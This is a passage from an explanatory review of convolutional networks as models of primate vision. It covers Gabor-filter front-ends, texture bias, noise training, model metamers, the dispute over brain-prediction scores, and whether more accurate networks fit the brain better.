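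The same study is relevant to the disagreement over whether hand-built or learned models predict V1 better. The fixed V1 stage explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in the recordings, more than any network with ordinary ImageNet training. When Dapello and colleagues used the parameters of the Gabor bank that Cadena and colleagues had tested, the figure dropped to 29.6 per cent. The earlier hand-built model had apparently predicted V1 less well than a trained network partly because its parameters were poorly chosen.

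Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, added fixed banks of filters, in particular Gabor functions, to convolutional networks. The altered networks tolerated noise better and were around 20 to 35 per cent more accurate on sets of images unlike those in training. Evans and colleagues argue that the filters make a network less likely to rely on shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the right answer in the training images but fail elsewhere.

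Neither design includes the centre-surround cells that precede V1 in animals. Dapello and colleagues suggested that modelling the retina and the geniculate body might help, and Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) followed up with Early Vision Networks, which place a model of subcortical processing before the V1 stage.

### Texture, shape and noise

Texture is the best-known example of a shortcut. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and another group of colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge an object by its texture, whereas people rely mainly on its shape. Photographs can hardly reveal the difference, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. The researchers used a computer to combine the two from different sources. Here is a simplified case, with one neuron that responds to the shape of a cat and one network unit that responds to its fur:

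```
                               neuron    network unit

photograph of a cat               1            1
photograph of an elephant         0            0
cat with an elephant's skin       1            0
elephant with a cat's fur         0            1
```

The unit correctly predicts the neuron's response to both photographs but to neither of the mixed images. First-layer filters do not show whether a unit prefers shape or texture, because a Gabor filter responds to both the outline of a cat and the hairs of its coat.

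Training can shift a network's preference from texture toward shape. One method repaints the training photographs so that their textures no longer match their categories, which makes shape the more reliable clue. But the third network in the first VOneNet table had trained on such images, along with specially designed noise, and adversarial attacks fooled it nearly as often as they fooled the ordinary network. Reliance on texture and sensitivity to adversarial patterns are therefore at least partly separate problems.

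Networks and people also respond differently to visible noise. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested both with objects hidden in noise, sometimes at the limit of visibility. White noise, in which each pixel varies independently, impaired networks unusually badly, and more than noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. The first layer may partly explain this, since Parthasarathy and colleagues found that ordinary training favours filters for high frequencies, where white noise is strong compared with a photograph.

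After training on noisy images, the networks resembled people more closely. They could predict how much noise a person could tolerate in each image before failing to recognise the object, and they also corresponded better to fMRI responses. This training changed neither the task nor the labels, so some of the differences from human vision must come from the clean photographs that networks are usually trained on.

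### Metamers

Adversarial examples show that networks react to things people ignore, but networks can also ignore things that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same responses as a photograph at one stage of a network.

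To make one, Feather and colleagues start from random noise and adjust its pixels to reduce

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph, x is the changing image and a(·) lists all the responses at the chosen stage. This differs from activation maximisation because the search has to reproduce the whole pattern of responses, not make a single unit respond as strongly as possible.

If two images produce the same responses at one stage of a network, later stages also respond identically to both, because they have no other input, and the network gives both images the same label. If people discarded the same information, they should still recognise the photograph's object in its metamer. Feather and colleagues required each metamer to match its photograph far better than two random photographs match each other, and to receive the same label from the network.

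People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, where chance was about 6 per cent. They easily recognised metamers from the early stages, which looked almost like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the end. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, but the networks labelled them as accurately as the photographs. The five networks in this experiment included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of neural prediction.

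Good performance in the early stages is only weak support for the comparison with V1. An early layer keeps nearly all the information in an image, so an image that matches its responses has to resemble the photograph. As Feather and colleagues point out, a stage that copied the image without processing it would also pass the test. The test can therefore rule out a model but not confirm one. For the first layer, it shows only that the layer keeps everything people need to recognise the object.

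Feather and colleagues also tried to improve the later stages by changing how the networks were trained. Five networks pretrained on larger collections of images showed the same decline, as did networks trained without labels, so labels aren't the cause. Training on repainted photographs made the metamers no more recognisable, so reliance on texture isn't the explanation. Adversarial training helped considerably, but training with random changes of equal size did not. Even so, people recognised the late metamers from every network less well than photographs.

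Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet, one with a V1 stage at the front and one that reduces aliasing by blurring its maps before shrinking them. The two were equally robust to adversarial patterns, but the version with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at the intermediate stages. Gabor filters at the front of a network therefore don't ensure that its later stages keep the same information as a person does.

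Across all the visual networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers was not reliably related to how well the network predicted responses in V1, V2, V4 or IT. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Recognisability was also unrelated to how well a network performed on unusual images such as silhouettes and line drawings (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). Training on larger image collections improves performance on such images.

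Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers as well. Across 219 stages, Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how often people gave a metamer the right label and how often other networks did. So much of the information that a standard network ignores is specific to that network. This limits the case for universality, because comparisons such as that of Mahner and colleagues use photographs, and networks can agree on photographs even if each discards different information from other images.

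People could have private blind spots of the same kind, so an image that matched one person's brain responses might look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can currently run this experiment, because the search needs access to every response in the system. Feather and colleagues argue that recognising objects doesn't require the peculiarities of networks, since several changes to training and wiring reduced them. This makes private blind spots in people less likely but doesn't rule them out. More recently, researchers have looked for human metamers without access to the brain, and *MAME* describes a search guided by what people report seeing.

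### The dispute over prediction scores

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers, one of the three researchers who had fitted networks with fixed biological filters, and colleagues published a broad critique of networks as models of human vision. They argued that a network can predict brain responses or human choices without sharing the mechanism behind them. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, they believed that researchers had not adequately tested networks against the findings of cognitive science. A proper test would vary one feature of a stimulus independently of the others and check whether the responses of networks and people change in the same way.

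Showing a network a cat with an elephant's skin is an experiment of this kind. The objection holds even when the recordings are noiseless and the regression has no faults, because a texture-based unit can still predict a shape-based neuron's responses if every test image is an ordinary photograph. Testing on held-out images, the usual remedy, doesn't help because they come from the same collection and have the same correlations between features.

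Networks do pass some tests with controlled stimuli. In the study of confidence and accuracy, changing the energy of a stimulus, which is related to its contrast, produced the same pattern of behaviour in people and networks. The change increased both the signal and its variability, a process that researchers had already proposed for people. Another explanation in the study is that the stimulus itself may produce the pattern in any system that has to classify it. In that case, the similar behaviour would come from a shared input, as similar filters in the first layer can.

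Golan and colleagues replied to Bowers that networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On this view, an architecture, a set of training images and a learning rule together make up one hypothesis, and a failed test rules out only that combination. The work on VOneNet fits this description well, because each altered version tests a claim about one component. So does the work on metamers, which ruled out labels and texture as explanations.

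The reply is a reasonable defence of the method. But experiments can't confirm a language, so people who adopt this defence can't also treat one network's good score as evidence that convolutional networks in general work like the brain. They have to say which features of the network the score supports, and show that a network without those features does worse.

It is also unclear which failures should count against a model. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that researchers often don't know which human functions a model needs to reproduce, and therefore what would falsify it. They ask, for example, whether a network should be subject to visual illusions. A model of the whole ventral stream might need to reproduce them, while a model meant to explain only how people name objects in clear photographs might not.

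Part of the dispute goes back to the 1970s, when David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished between levels of analysis: the problem a visual system solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and its physical machinery. A network and a brain could solve the same problem by different steps. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* notes that Poggio later questioned whether the levels can be separated, and that work on colour illusions and perceived differences between images suggests that architecture affects which solution a system finds. If so, similar behaviour would be somewhat better evidence of similar steps, but only for networks whose architecture resembles the brain's in the relevant way.

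### More accurate networks

Linsley, Serre and colleagues argued in 2023, and again in 2025, that networks have become worse models of the visual system as they have become more accurate at recognition. The 2014 result of Yamins and colleagues had given reason to hope that better recognition would keep producing better models of the brain.

Results from V1 partly agree. In the comparison by Dapello and colleagues, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 explained V1 responses better than any network with ordinary training. However, the version in the first VOneNet table was 13 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on unaltered photographs. The Brain-Score comparison by Parthasarathy and colleagues also found that more accurate networks did not match V1 and V2 better.

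Accuracy did help in IT and in matching human recognition, however, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline. The result may depend on which networks and recordings a study includes. If accuracy stopped helping only beyond a certain level, a collection with many older, weaker networks could still show a positive correlation overall.

Accuracy may also not be the cause of any decline, because more accurate networks usually differ from older ones in size, architecture and training images too. Adversarial training leaves the architecture unchanged and lowers accuracy, but it improves the fit to V1 and makes metamers easier to recognise. Training with noise brings a network closer to people in behaviour and fMRI responses. These comparisons suggest that a network's likeness to the brain depends more on what it is trained to withstand than on its accuracy.
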